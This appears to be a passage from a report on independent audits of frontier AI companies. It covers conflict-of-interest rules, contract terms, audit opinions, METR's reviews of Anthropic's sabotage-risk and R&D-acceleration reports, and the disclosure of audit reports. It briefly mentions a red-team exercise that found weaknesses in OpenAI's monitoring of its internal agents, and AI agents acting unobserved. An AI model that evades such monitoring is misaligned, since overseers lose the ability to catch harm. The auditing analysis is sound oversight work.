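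AEF-1 gives evaluators a common form for these disclosures. The AI Evaluator Forum published the standard and its checklist on 4 December 2025 as *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The standard's early users include METR, which completed the checklist for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce, which will use the standard to document its pilot at OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce also founded the Forum and chairs it.

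Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes several of the clauses on independence and finds gaps in each.

Under Section 2.2, the evaluator must be able to state that the developer under evaluation "did not exercise organizational or financial control" over it. The clause does not mention competitors, so OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. Bak-Coleman compares the clause with the rules of two American heart associations, under which a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

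Section 2.4 of AEF-1 requires the evaluator to disclose clearly any potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. Its third item covers shareholdings, including stakes that a competitor holds in the evaluator. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work.

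Under the fifth item, evaluators state whether anyone on the evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor. The word "simultaneously" excludes past and future jobs. One person on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still truthfully answer "No". A METR researcher who had left OpenAI worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist does not mention the earlier job. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

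Bak-Coleman also considers the standard too lenient about family and friends. In a hypothetical case, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and founds an evaluator with money from their father's charity. Their father has also invested in the AI company. The sister then offers the man a well-paid job while he is evaluating her company. No specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this.

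The gaps are real, but the example slightly overstates them. The general duty in section 2.4 covers any relevant potential conflict, so an honest evaluator would have to disclose the sister, the father and the job offer. Bak-Coleman takes the METR job talks from METR's own disclosures, which suggests that conscientious evaluators already go beyond the checklist. A careless or dishonest evaluator would answer only the checklist's questions. A commissioning party can close most of the gaps with a contract that extends the employment question to the past four years and to any job talks, adds close relatives, and applies the rule on control to competitors.

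No disclosure form can remove the evaluator's fear of losing future access, as Bak-Coleman points out.

### A model clause

The invented developer and its auditor could adopt the following terms, which a lawyer would have to adapt to local law:

The company and the auditor can agree to the following terms before the audit begins. The auditor decides the content, wording and conclusions of the report and will publish it without needing the company's approval. The company may comment on the draft for ten working days, and if it does not reply, it consents to publication. It may require the removal of a passage only to protect trade secrets, customers' data, personal privacy, security or public safety, and it must name the ground for each removal. It may not remove a conclusion or withhold a type of result that the parties agreed in advance to publish. The auditor may mark every removal, comment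 on the ground given, and state how the removal affects the conclusions and what readers can verify. Restrictions on an unreleased model end when the company releases it, and after six months at the latest. The company may reject a member of the audit team only for a stated reason of security, confidentiality or conflict of interest. The auditor may publish these terms, all payments and other benefits, and every request for access that the company refused. The board's safety committee receives the unredacted report on the day the auditor completes it. An outside arbiter decides disputes within 15 working days, and the auditor publishes the undisputed text on time. The company will not sue the auditor or end its access because of a report that complies with these terms.

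A developer will probably resist the third term most, because that term stops it from hiding a number after seeing it. If the developer refuses, the auditor can still accept the work as long as the fourth and seventh terms remain. Readers would then get a less complete report, but they would know why.

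## Reaching a conclusion, writing it up and following it up

When testing ends, the auditor's evidence may well conflict. The invented developer, for example, claimed in its audit that staff reviewed every serious alert about its AI agents within 24 hours. The head of safety says this is true, and the written procedure requires it. But two reviewers tell the auditor that alerts raised on a Saturday usually wait until Monday. The records list 120 serious alerts for the quarter, nine of which waited longer than 24 hours. The auditor also triggers a harmless test alert at 10 a.m. on a Saturday, and nobody opens it until 9 a.m. on Monday.

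### Weighing the evidence

The head of safety's statement, even if sincere, is evidence only of what management believes, and the procedure is evidence only of what staff are supposed to do. The records are better evidence, as long as nobody can alter them afterwards. The Saturday test is the auditor's own observation, but it covers a single weekend. The interviews, the records and the test are much more convincing together, because they come from separate sources and agree.

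The IAASB's general standard requires accountants to ask the company for a written statement that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of, but such a statement does not count as sufficient evidence on its own. If two sources contradict each other, the auditor has to do more work to find out why. Here, that could mean comparing the alert records with the raw logs of the computers that the reviewers used.

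Much of the evidence in an AI audit comes from the company's own tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends repeating tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. Repeating a test can expose a scoring error or show that a small change in wording reverses the result. The auditor should also review how the tests were designed, because repeating a badly designed test doesn't correct its design. For example, a hacking exercise may measure puzzle-solving more than the ability to attack a real network. Finally, the auditor checks whether the company's conclusion follows from its results.

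The Forum's advice on what to repeat is sensible but incomplete, because a company that invented a result would probably invent an unsurprising one. The auditor should also repeat some tests chosen at random.

### Correcting the draft

Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, without undue influence on the conclusions. The auditor can separate correction from influence by writing down and dating a provisional conclusion before the company sees the draft. The company then has to support each correction with evidence, and the auditor records what changed as a result.

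Suppose the invented developer disputes the auditor's count of nine late alerts. It shows that for four of them, the software recorded when a reviewer closed the alert instead of when the reviewer first opened it. The auditor confirms this in the raw logs and corrects the number to five, all raised at weekends. The developer also asks the auditor to leave out two of the five because they turned out to be false alarms. The claim covered every alert the software labelled serious, so those two stay in and the claim is still false.

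A company may also revise a document while the auditor is reviewing it. METR had finished its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the 11 February 2026 version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, when it received a revised version on 3 March. METR published separate reviews of the two versions, with an appendix on the differences, and promised an update if the final public version changed in ways that affected its opinions. Readers can therefore see what METR thought of the original text, including faults that would have gone unrecorded if METR had published only the second review.

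### Clean, qualified, adverse or no conclusion

Accountants have four forms of conclusion, and the IAASB's standard applies them to subjects other than company accounts as well.

| Form | When the auditor uses it | Example from the agent audit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ("unmodified") | The evidence is sufficient and reveals no material fault | "The software monitored at least 99% of agent sessions, in all material respects." |
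| Qualified | There is a material fault or gap in the evidence, but its effect is limited | "Except for alerts raised at weekends, staff reviewed serious alerts within 24 hours." |
| Adverse | There is a material fault, and it is pervasive | "The software did not flag 90% of harmful test sessions." |
| None ("disclaimer") | The missing evidence could conceal a material and pervasive fault | "We did not receive the session logs and give no conclusion on coverage." |

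A fault is pervasive if it affects many parts of the subject or a substantial proportion of it, or if readers can't properly understand the subject without knowing about it. This takes judgement. If five out of 120 alerts were late, that is about 4%, which suggests a qualified conclusion. But if agents can reliably act unobserved every weekend, an adverse conclusion would be easy to defend.

A scope limitation means that the auditor could not get evidence it needed. The records may have been lost by accident, the relevant event may have happened before the auditor arrived, or the company may have refused to provide the evidence. If the auditor can get equally good evidence another way, there is no limitation to report. Otherwise the auditor must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or, where the law allows, withdraw. The IAASB tells accountants to turn down work if they expect restrictions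 in the proposed terms to prevent them from giving a conclusion, unless the law requires them to accept.

Missing evidence doesn't always prevent a conclusion. Suppose a developer claims that its software monitored at least 99% of agent sessions, but has lost the logs for 2,000 of the 40,000 sessions in scope. If the software monitored all the other 38,000, coverage is between 95% and 100%, and the auditor can't tell whether the claim is true. But if the auditor finds 500 unmonitored sessions among the 38,000, coverage is at most 98.75%, and the claim is false whatever the lost logs contained.

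A developer that expects an adverse conclusion has an incentive to withhold records in the hope of getting a disclaimer instead, because a disclaimer sounds less like the developer's fault. Under the IAASB's rules, an auditor who reports a scope limitation must still describe any material faults it knows about. An AI auditor should also state who caused the limitation. An auditor's withdrawal is worse for outsiders than a disclaimer, because they may never learn that the audit took place.

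A limitation differs from an exclusion that the parties agreed on beforehand. In the scope example, the contractors' sessions were outside the audit, so the auditor could give a clean conclusion on the rest. If those sessions had been in scope and the company had withheld the records, the auditor would have had to qualify the conclusion or give none.

### What the full report contains

Brundage and colleagues propose a standard structure for audit reports that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Together with the accountants' rules and METR's habits, this suggests the following contents:

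- who commissioned the audit, who paid for it, and whom the report is for
- the systems, practices and risks examined, the exclusions, and the exact period
- the criteria, quoted in full, including the version of any company policy
- the level of assurance, the access the auditor received, and every request that the company refused
- the methods, the evidence for and against each conclusion, and which evidence came from the company
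- a separate conclusion on each claim, in one of the four forms
- any disagreement within the audit team, and what would change the conclusion
- recommendations, the company's reply, and a date for checking the fixes
- the conditions under which the conclusions expire
- conflicts of interest, the lead auditor's signature and the date.

Readers need to know the period an audit covers, and it is easy to state. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* gives its period, 16 February to 16 March 2026, near the top. Separating the company's evidence from the auditor's takes more effort. In its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. It also said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

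### METR's assessments of Anthropic

METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's safety claims since October 2025. These reviews are narrower than the audits Brundage and colleagues want, but they are the best public example of how an outside body's conclusions can develop.

The first concerned a trial report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low, but disagreed with parts of the argument and recommended improvements.

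According to METR (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and provided further evidence in writing and in conversation, and both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions. This exchange probably improved both documents, but as a result readers can't easily tell which of the original arguments METR found weak. METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

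In May 2026, METR (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion about the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI would automate AI research. METR did not think the section's conclusion was adequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought the argument overlooked how AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

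In accountants' terms, this would be an adverse opinion if the criterion was that the report should justify its conclusion. It did not settle whether the conclusion was true. A headline such as "Evaluator rejects Anthropic's safety claim" would have suggested that METR had found the conclusion false, while a company could suggest that METR had confirmed it by pointing out that METR had found no danger.

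#### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's largest assessment of Anthropic came out on 5 November 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview staff. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about 15 interviews. They studied benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI.

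METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this partly on an index that combines the results of many benchmarks, comparing how quickly the index rose before and after October 2025.

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
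| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval is narrower than METR's real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Not everyone on the METR team agreed with the main conclusion. METR said the lower figure of 1.4 may be due to the index underrating Anthropic's earlier models, or to Anthropic tuning its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

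In informal Slack polls, staff gave a far higher estimate, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it describes the speed of individual work rather than of research overall. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the training run. If METR had reported what employees believed, its estimate would have been several times too high, judging by METR's own later measurement.

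METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, though one researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. He notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. According to Brinsa, METR had not asked to try the unreleased models.

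#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic let METR publish METR's main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed what was missing, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

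The explanation is plausible, because a rival could learn a lot from knowing which improvements to algorithms had worked. It is also very broad, since almost anything that explains why one company is progressing quickly could help another do the same. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it and warned that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote to a British parliamentary committee on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work. The company's agreement is some reassurance that METR did not misread the hidden evidence, although readers can't check the company's reading either.

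METR had seen the redacted evidence and could use it, so these redactions were not a scope limitation. But Anthropic did narrow the scope midway through, when it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question, and it disclosed the change so that readers would know not to treat the report as evidence that Anthropic devotes enough computing power to safety.

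#### The August risk report and the threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Brinsa reports both wordings.

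METR's review agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. This is close to a qualified conclusion. Anthropic understated how fast its research might be going by publishing only one side of a close judgement, though it had not invented a number. Nobody could have noticed this from the public version alone, which is a strong argument for having someone compare it with the full report.

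On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. An earlier version had said only that the company "may imminently meet" it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the new wording, which bases the decision on the company's expectations of future models and its "overall rate of progress", and not on anything it had seen current models do. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a document about that model's abilities and risks dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but that this was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected progress.

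METR's report may have contributed to Anthropic's announcement, but the public evidence can't establish that it did. Although the order of events fits, Anthropic did not give the report as its reason, and it had the same internal data all along. Its lawyers, its own researchers or the coming share sale could have led to the same decision.

### Whether companies visibly respond

The same difficulty affects a much larger study. On 18 November 2026, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined whether AI companies act on the risks that outsiders find. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 separate findings in these reports and narrowed them down:

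- 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.
- 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
- 154 of those 179, or 86%, had no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public.

Twenty-five findings, or 14%, had a visible response. Governments did slightly better by a looser measure. The researchers found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

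To count as a response, a company had to describe a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. A company that read a report and fixed the problem without saying so would count as not having responded. The share of findings that companies ignored is therefore probably lower than 86%, though nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

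The researchers also had to judge which findings were significant and which responses were proportionate, and others might judge differently. One of them, Stephen Casper, also contributed to the proposal by Brundage and colleagues for frontier AI audits. Most of the 449 reports were probably not commissioned audits, so the study can't show whether a contract with terms for follow-up would work better.

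Even so, the result is worrying. Publicly crediting an outsider for a fix takes a company little effort and would often be good publicity, so if companies fixed most of these problems, they missed many chances to show it. The Belfer Center compares AI evaluation with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently.

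### Fixing faults and checking the fixes

A contract can supply some of those mechanisms. It could give the company 20 working days to respond to each recommendation, either accepting it and setting a deadline for the fix or rejecting it with reasons. The auditor would then check the fix and publish the result as a dated addendum. The original conclusion should stay in the record, because it is still true of the period the audit covered.

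METR and OpenAI have done part of this voluntarily. METR's *Updates* lists an October 2025 page with METR's recommendations on safety experiments for OpenAI's gpt-oss models and OpenAI's follow-up. It also lists a three-week exercise in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this. Until someone does, customers have only OpenAI's word for the repairs, as they did for the original system.

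The auditor should check a fix with new test cases rather than repeat the test that exposed the fault. In the redaction example, the fictional developer's software flagged only 150 of 200 harmful test sessions, mostly because it did not read files that the agents shared. If the developer has since seen those sessions, it could adjust the software to catch them and little else, so the auditor writes 200 new ones. The software flags 184 of these, or 92%, which meets the 90% threshold. But with a sample this size, the rate across all similar sessions could plausibly be between about 88% and 96%, so the addendum should give the number of sessions as well as the percentage.

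The auditor should also check whether the repair caused new faults. For example, software that has to read thousands of shared files might fall behind and skip some sessions.

### When a conclusion expires

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once the main assumptions behind them no longer hold. In the agent audit, the findings lapse if the developer replaces the monitoring software or moves more than 25% of sessions to a new model. For example, if 11,000 of the developer's 40,000 sessions in the third quarter of 2027 use a new model, the share is 27.5% and the findings lapse.

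However, somebody has to notice the change. The contract can require the developer to report it to the auditor within five working days and to stop advertising the old result. The auditor can keep a public page showing which of its reports are still valid. Software patches also need their own rule, because the parties could argue about whether a large patch amounts to a replacement.

When an audit's conclusions expire, the auditor can repeat only some of the work. How quickly staff open alerts depends little on which model the agents use, so the auditor could keep its conclusion about that and check only a few recent weekends. The detection rate needs a full new test, because a new model may misbehave in ways that the software has never encountered. A serious incident should also lead to a new review, even if no model has changed, since it may show that the original conclusion was wrong.

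In its 2025 trial report, Anthropic claimed that its assessment also applied to future models within a stated range. This saves a lot of repeated work when a new model is nearly identical to the old one. But someone has to decide whether the new model falls within the range, and the developer is under pressure to release it. An auditor could decide in a few days by comparing the two models on a small set of tests agreed in advance, and order a full re-audit if the results differ by more than an agreed margin.

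## Deciding who receives the full report and who gets a summary

The contract settles what the company may remove from the published version, but the company and the auditor also have to decide who receives which version. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the public could get a standard summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions.

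### Reasons to restrict a report

Publishing some passages would do harm no matter how much time had passed. If a model gave the auditor a working method for making a pathogen more contagious, for example, only a few specialists should ever read the transcript. Users' private conversations also need lasting protection, although the auditor can usually publish totals instead.

Most other reasons for secrecy expire. A security hole is dangerous until the company closes it, so the company needs time to fix it. It also needs a deadline, because it has less reason to hurry if it can keep the hole secret indefinitely. The auditor can publish its secret test questions after retiring the test. Some trade secrets, such as a cheaper training method, may deserve protection for years, while others, such as the abilities of an unreleased model, are usually secret only until the model's release.

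Staff will speak less frankly if they expect their words to be made public. Often they are most afraid of their own manager reading them, and that manager may be among the executives entitled to the full report. The auditor should therefore leave interviewees' names out of every version of the report and keep them only in its working papers.

Companies may also write less frankly if they expect their reports to be released. The European Commission defended its refusal to release an online platform's risk assessment by saying that early release could discourage platforms from including some information in later reports. This justifies a delay at most, because the law that requires these assessments also requires platforms to publish a version of them within months.

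Some companies would rather not know about their faults. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA said lawyers had told her that their company would lose its "plausible deniability" if an audit found a problem it couldn't fix. She called this the most common reason she didn't get a job. A duty to publish could well deter more companies, at least where audits are voluntary. But confidentiality would not remove the lawyers' worry, because the company would still learn about the problem from a secret report.

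### Reasons to publish it

Readers who can see the auditor's reasoning can check it, tell when the company quotes it selectively, and compare companies. The Markup reported that non-disclosure agreements cover almost all audits of algorithms, which prevents firms from comparing each other's work.

Publishing audits lets outside researchers analyse them and notice how few there are. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they could find under New York City's law on hiring software as of early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a public audit.

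A published audit may also help people harmed by an AI system. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* points out that a rejected applicant who sues over a biased algorithm would often need hiring data on many other candidates. An audit report wouldn't contain all that data, but the applicant's lawyer could learn from it which groups the auditor compared and where it found gaps between them. The company would obviously prefer to avoid this, so the applicant's interest is a good reason not to let the company alone decide who sees the full report.

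### HireVue: a report that critics could not quote

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on video interviews and games. In April and May 2020, ORCAA audited one use of it, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client and groups that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and it reviewed the company's documents. It accepted HireVue's word on which improvements the company had already made. In its eight-page *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), ORCAA wrote that the audit "was not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms".

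In January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced in a press release that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA's sentence was almost the same but began with "The assessments", meaning the ready-made ones. HireVue replaced "The" with its own name in brackets, so the sentence seemed to cover all its products, including custom assessments, which ORCAA had not examined. HireVue told The Markup that the press release did specify that the audit covered one scenario.

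Engler (2021) explained in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* that he could download the report only after agreeing not to share it in any way. He could tell his readers that HireVue had misrepresented the audit, but he couldn't settle the matter by showing them the two passages side by side. HireVue maintained that it had been transparent because the report was publicly available, although only HireVue was free to quote it.

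HireVue's chief data scientist later told The Markup that the company and ORCAA had chosen a "representative" use case. ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall", a contradiction that a reader can see only with both texts.

The secrecy did little to protect HireVue's legitimate interests. According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, the report contains no analysis of training data or code. It describes how HireVue tests for and corrects bias, but HireVue was already writing a journal article about this. Readers could download the full report by April 2022, as HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) noted, but most of the press coverage was over a year old by then.

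### Pymetrics: secret code and a published paper

Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, worked with researchers from Northeastern University on an audit that Brookings describes as much more thorough. The researchers examined seven models, some of which they picked at random from recent clients, and did not tell the company in advance what they would do. They had access to source code, data and documents under a non-disclosure agreement but kept the right to report publicly. They published the audit as a conference paper. Pymetrics funded the audit with a grant that the researchers received before the results were in.

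The pymetrics audit is only one case, but it shows that an auditor can protect a company's code and still publish its own reasoning. However, the paper omitted bias statistics for the finished models, although the researchers established that the process for building them met a legal standard for non-discrimination.

Such statistics matter because tools with very different results can both pass an audit. Under the American "four-fifths rule", which ORCAA explains in its report, a tool raises concern if one group's pass rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose 75% of men and 70% of women pass with one tool, a ratio of 0.93. With a second tool, 75% of men and 61% of women pass, a ratio of 0.81. Both tools meet the rule. An employer who wants to treat women fairly would much prefer the first tool, but can't tell them apart if both auditors publish only "passed".

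Ryan Carrier, who runs ForHumanity, an organisation that certifies AI auditors, made a more basic criticism of both reports. He told HR Brew that work like this was "a consulting gig", not an audit. Publishing a report lets outsiders debate whether the work was an audit, even if it doesn't settle the question.

### Six groups of readers

Readers need different versions because they have different decisions to make.

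| Reader | Decision | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Whether to stop a release or overrule management | Full report, directly from the auditor |
| Commissioning party, if it isn't the company | Whether to insure, invest or buy | Full report, under confidentiality |
| Regulator | Whether the company broke the law | Full report, with a reason for every public redaction |
| Customers under confidentiality | Whether the product is safe for their use | Detailed results for the products they use |
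| Vetted researchers | Whether the auditor's method and reasoning were sound | Methods and selected evidence on a secured computer, with a right to publish conclusions |
| Public | Whether to trust the company and its auditor | Redacted report and a short summary |

Customers who read the full report under a confidentiality agreement can ask hard questions, but they can't warn anyone else. They may also care about different risks than the people the system affects. More than 700 companies used HireVue's software in early 2021, but a wrong score mainly hurt job applicants, who were not HireVue's customers. Similarly, the victim of a cyberattack carried out with the help of an AI model may never have bought anything from the model's developer.

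Vetted researchers have no established right to read AI audits. The closest precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which entitles qualified researchers to certain data from large online platforms. The European Commission fined the platform X €120 million under the Act. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, investigators found, among other things, that X imposed restrictive eligibility rules, slow reviews and tight quotas on researchers. An AI developer that vetted its own critics would also be tempted to restrict access, so the auditor or a regulator should do the vetting.

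### SOC 2 and SOC 3

Software companies already use a two-version system for security audits. SOC (System and Organization Controls) reports follow standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type 1 SOC 2 report, an accountant assesses the design of a company's controls on one date. A Type 2 report covers how the controls worked over a period and includes the accountant's tests and their results. Companies usually share SOC 2 reports only with customers, prospective customers and others who understand the system, under a confidentiality agreement.

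A SOC 3 report is for anyone. It contains the accountant's opinion but leaves out the detailed tests and results.

Suppose an accountant checks the login accounts of 25 former employees and finds two still open a week after the people left. The accountant may judge this fault too small to change the opinion, so the SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports both contain a clean opinion. A bank that reads the SOC 2 report learns about the two accounts and can ask whether anyone used them, but the SOC 3 report doesn't mention them.

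This division makes sense for ordinary business software, because the bank bears much of the risk and sees the details. It suits frontier AI less well, because many of the people at risk are not customers. A public summary of an AI audit should therefore list significant faults even if they did not change the conclusion.

### The Digital Services Act: the whole report and a redacted one

The Digital Services Act (DSA) legally requires both versions. Article 37 requires every very large online platform and search engine to have an independent auditor check its compliance at least once a year. Under Article 42, the company must send the complete report to the European Commission and a national regulator without undue delay. Within three months of receiving the report, it must also publish a version of it, along with its own risk assessment and its response to the auditor's recommendations.

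The platform may remove information from the public version if publication might disclose confidential information, create significant security vulnerabilities, undermine public security or harm users. It must then give the regulators its reasons.

Under the European Commission's *Q&A audit reports under Digital Services Act*, information must meet three conditions to count as confidential: only a limited number of people may know it, its disclosure must be liable to cause serious harm, and the interest in secrecy must deserve protection when weighed against the public's interest in reading it. A company cannot claim that a whole report is confidential, and it should mark each redaction visibly, for example with black bars, so that readers can see how much is missing. These rules would prohibit many of the redactions that AI developers' current contracts allow.

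The first published round, at the end of 2024, covered 19 services. According to the magazine Compact (2026), every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. The auditors were evidently willing to criticize, but the published reports also showed serious weaknesses in their work.

For *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) read most of the reports. In its audit of Facebook, Ernst & Young (EY) had given no conclusion on 14 provisions, arguing that the Commission was investigating the company and might hold contrary evidence. Holznagel found nothing in Article 37 that allows this, and pointed out that the consulting firm FTI had continued to audit X on provisions under investigation. He also found EY's contract with Facebook's parent company in an appendix to the Facebook report. The two companies had agreed that EY would not offer legal interpretations. EY often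 copied the text of the law as its criteria and added Facebook's own definitions of vague terms.

Auditors from the large accounting firms also disclaimed any opinion on how the platforms' algorithms were designed and operated. Holznagel considered this a retreat from one of the most important parts of the audit. A reader who saw only the overall verdict would have missed all of these limits.

A Commission official told MLex, a regulatory news service, that the auditors had done the first round "diligently" and that it was largely a success. The Commission had the complete reports, but Holznagel, who had only the public ones, was the one who published a detailed list of faults. One official's remark isn't the Commission's full assessment, and staff may have raised objections in private. Still, the contrast is a good argument for letting outsiders read the reports even when a capable regulator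 has them too.

Publication also revealed how platforms interpret their duties. Facebook defines "timely" handling of certain complaints as 72 hours. It considers users to be posting illegal content "frequently" once they reach seven infringements in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. Other platforms, users and courts can now ask whether these definitions are too lenient.

The second round of audit reports appeared in late 2025, though Temu and XNXX had not published theirs by early December, according to Compact. By then X had replaced FTI, which had written the most critical report Holznagel read. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X hired the accounting firm BDO instead of working on FTI's recommendations. Publication let people notice the change of auditor but did not prevent it.

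### Facebook: what the regulator did with the full reports

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had full access to outside audits of Facebook's privacy programme. After the FTC accused the company of deceiving users about privacy, a settlement required it to get an outside assessment of the programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which submitted reports in 2013, 2015 and 2017.

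The public saw little of these assessments. When Facebook gave journalists a redacted letter about the 2013 assessment, it said the missing part contained trade secrets and did not alter the findings (Ortutay, 2013), but nobody outside could check that. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the published versions of the three assessments had dozens of blank pages. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, concluded that the public had learned little from such reports because of the redactions and the "almost impenetrable language".

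PwC concluded each time that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance. During part of the same period, an app collected data on up to 87 million people without their consent and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. EPIC, an American privacy group, points out that Facebook discovered the transfer during the period of the last assessment.

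The main problem was probably weak evidence rather than the redactions. Gray inferred from the public text that PwC had relied heavily on Facebook management's own assertions about its privacy programme. If she is right, the complete report would not have given readers much better evidence.

FTC staff read the reports and found a gap in their scope, but the FTC did not make anyone fill it. EPIC obtained a June 2015 letter in which the FTC noted that PwC had excluded "any independently operated affiliates" and hadn't shown how Facebook dealt with the companies it was buying. The FTC raised a similar concern in June 2017. According to EPIC, the FTC then accepted written assurances from Facebook and PwC without further inquiry. EPIC was suing the FTC at the time, so it had reason to stress the agency's failings, but the letters support its account of what the FTC asked.

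A later assessment was more critical. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports that an outside assessor found "substantial" shortfalls in Facebook's new privacy programme. The published version of the 230-page report left out the full explanation of these shortfalls.

This task would be harder for an AI regulator, because it needs some of the same scarce experts as the auditors and developers. A small office could still do useful work by focusing on a few questions for each report: what the auditor could not examine, which conclusions were unfavourable, which repairs are overdue, and whether the public summary matches the full text. Perhaps two people could do this in a week per report. Repeating the auditor's technical tests would take far more staff, so the regulator could do this for only a random sample of reports. It would also need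 the power to order more work when the answers are poor.

### Could freedom-of-information law expose the report?

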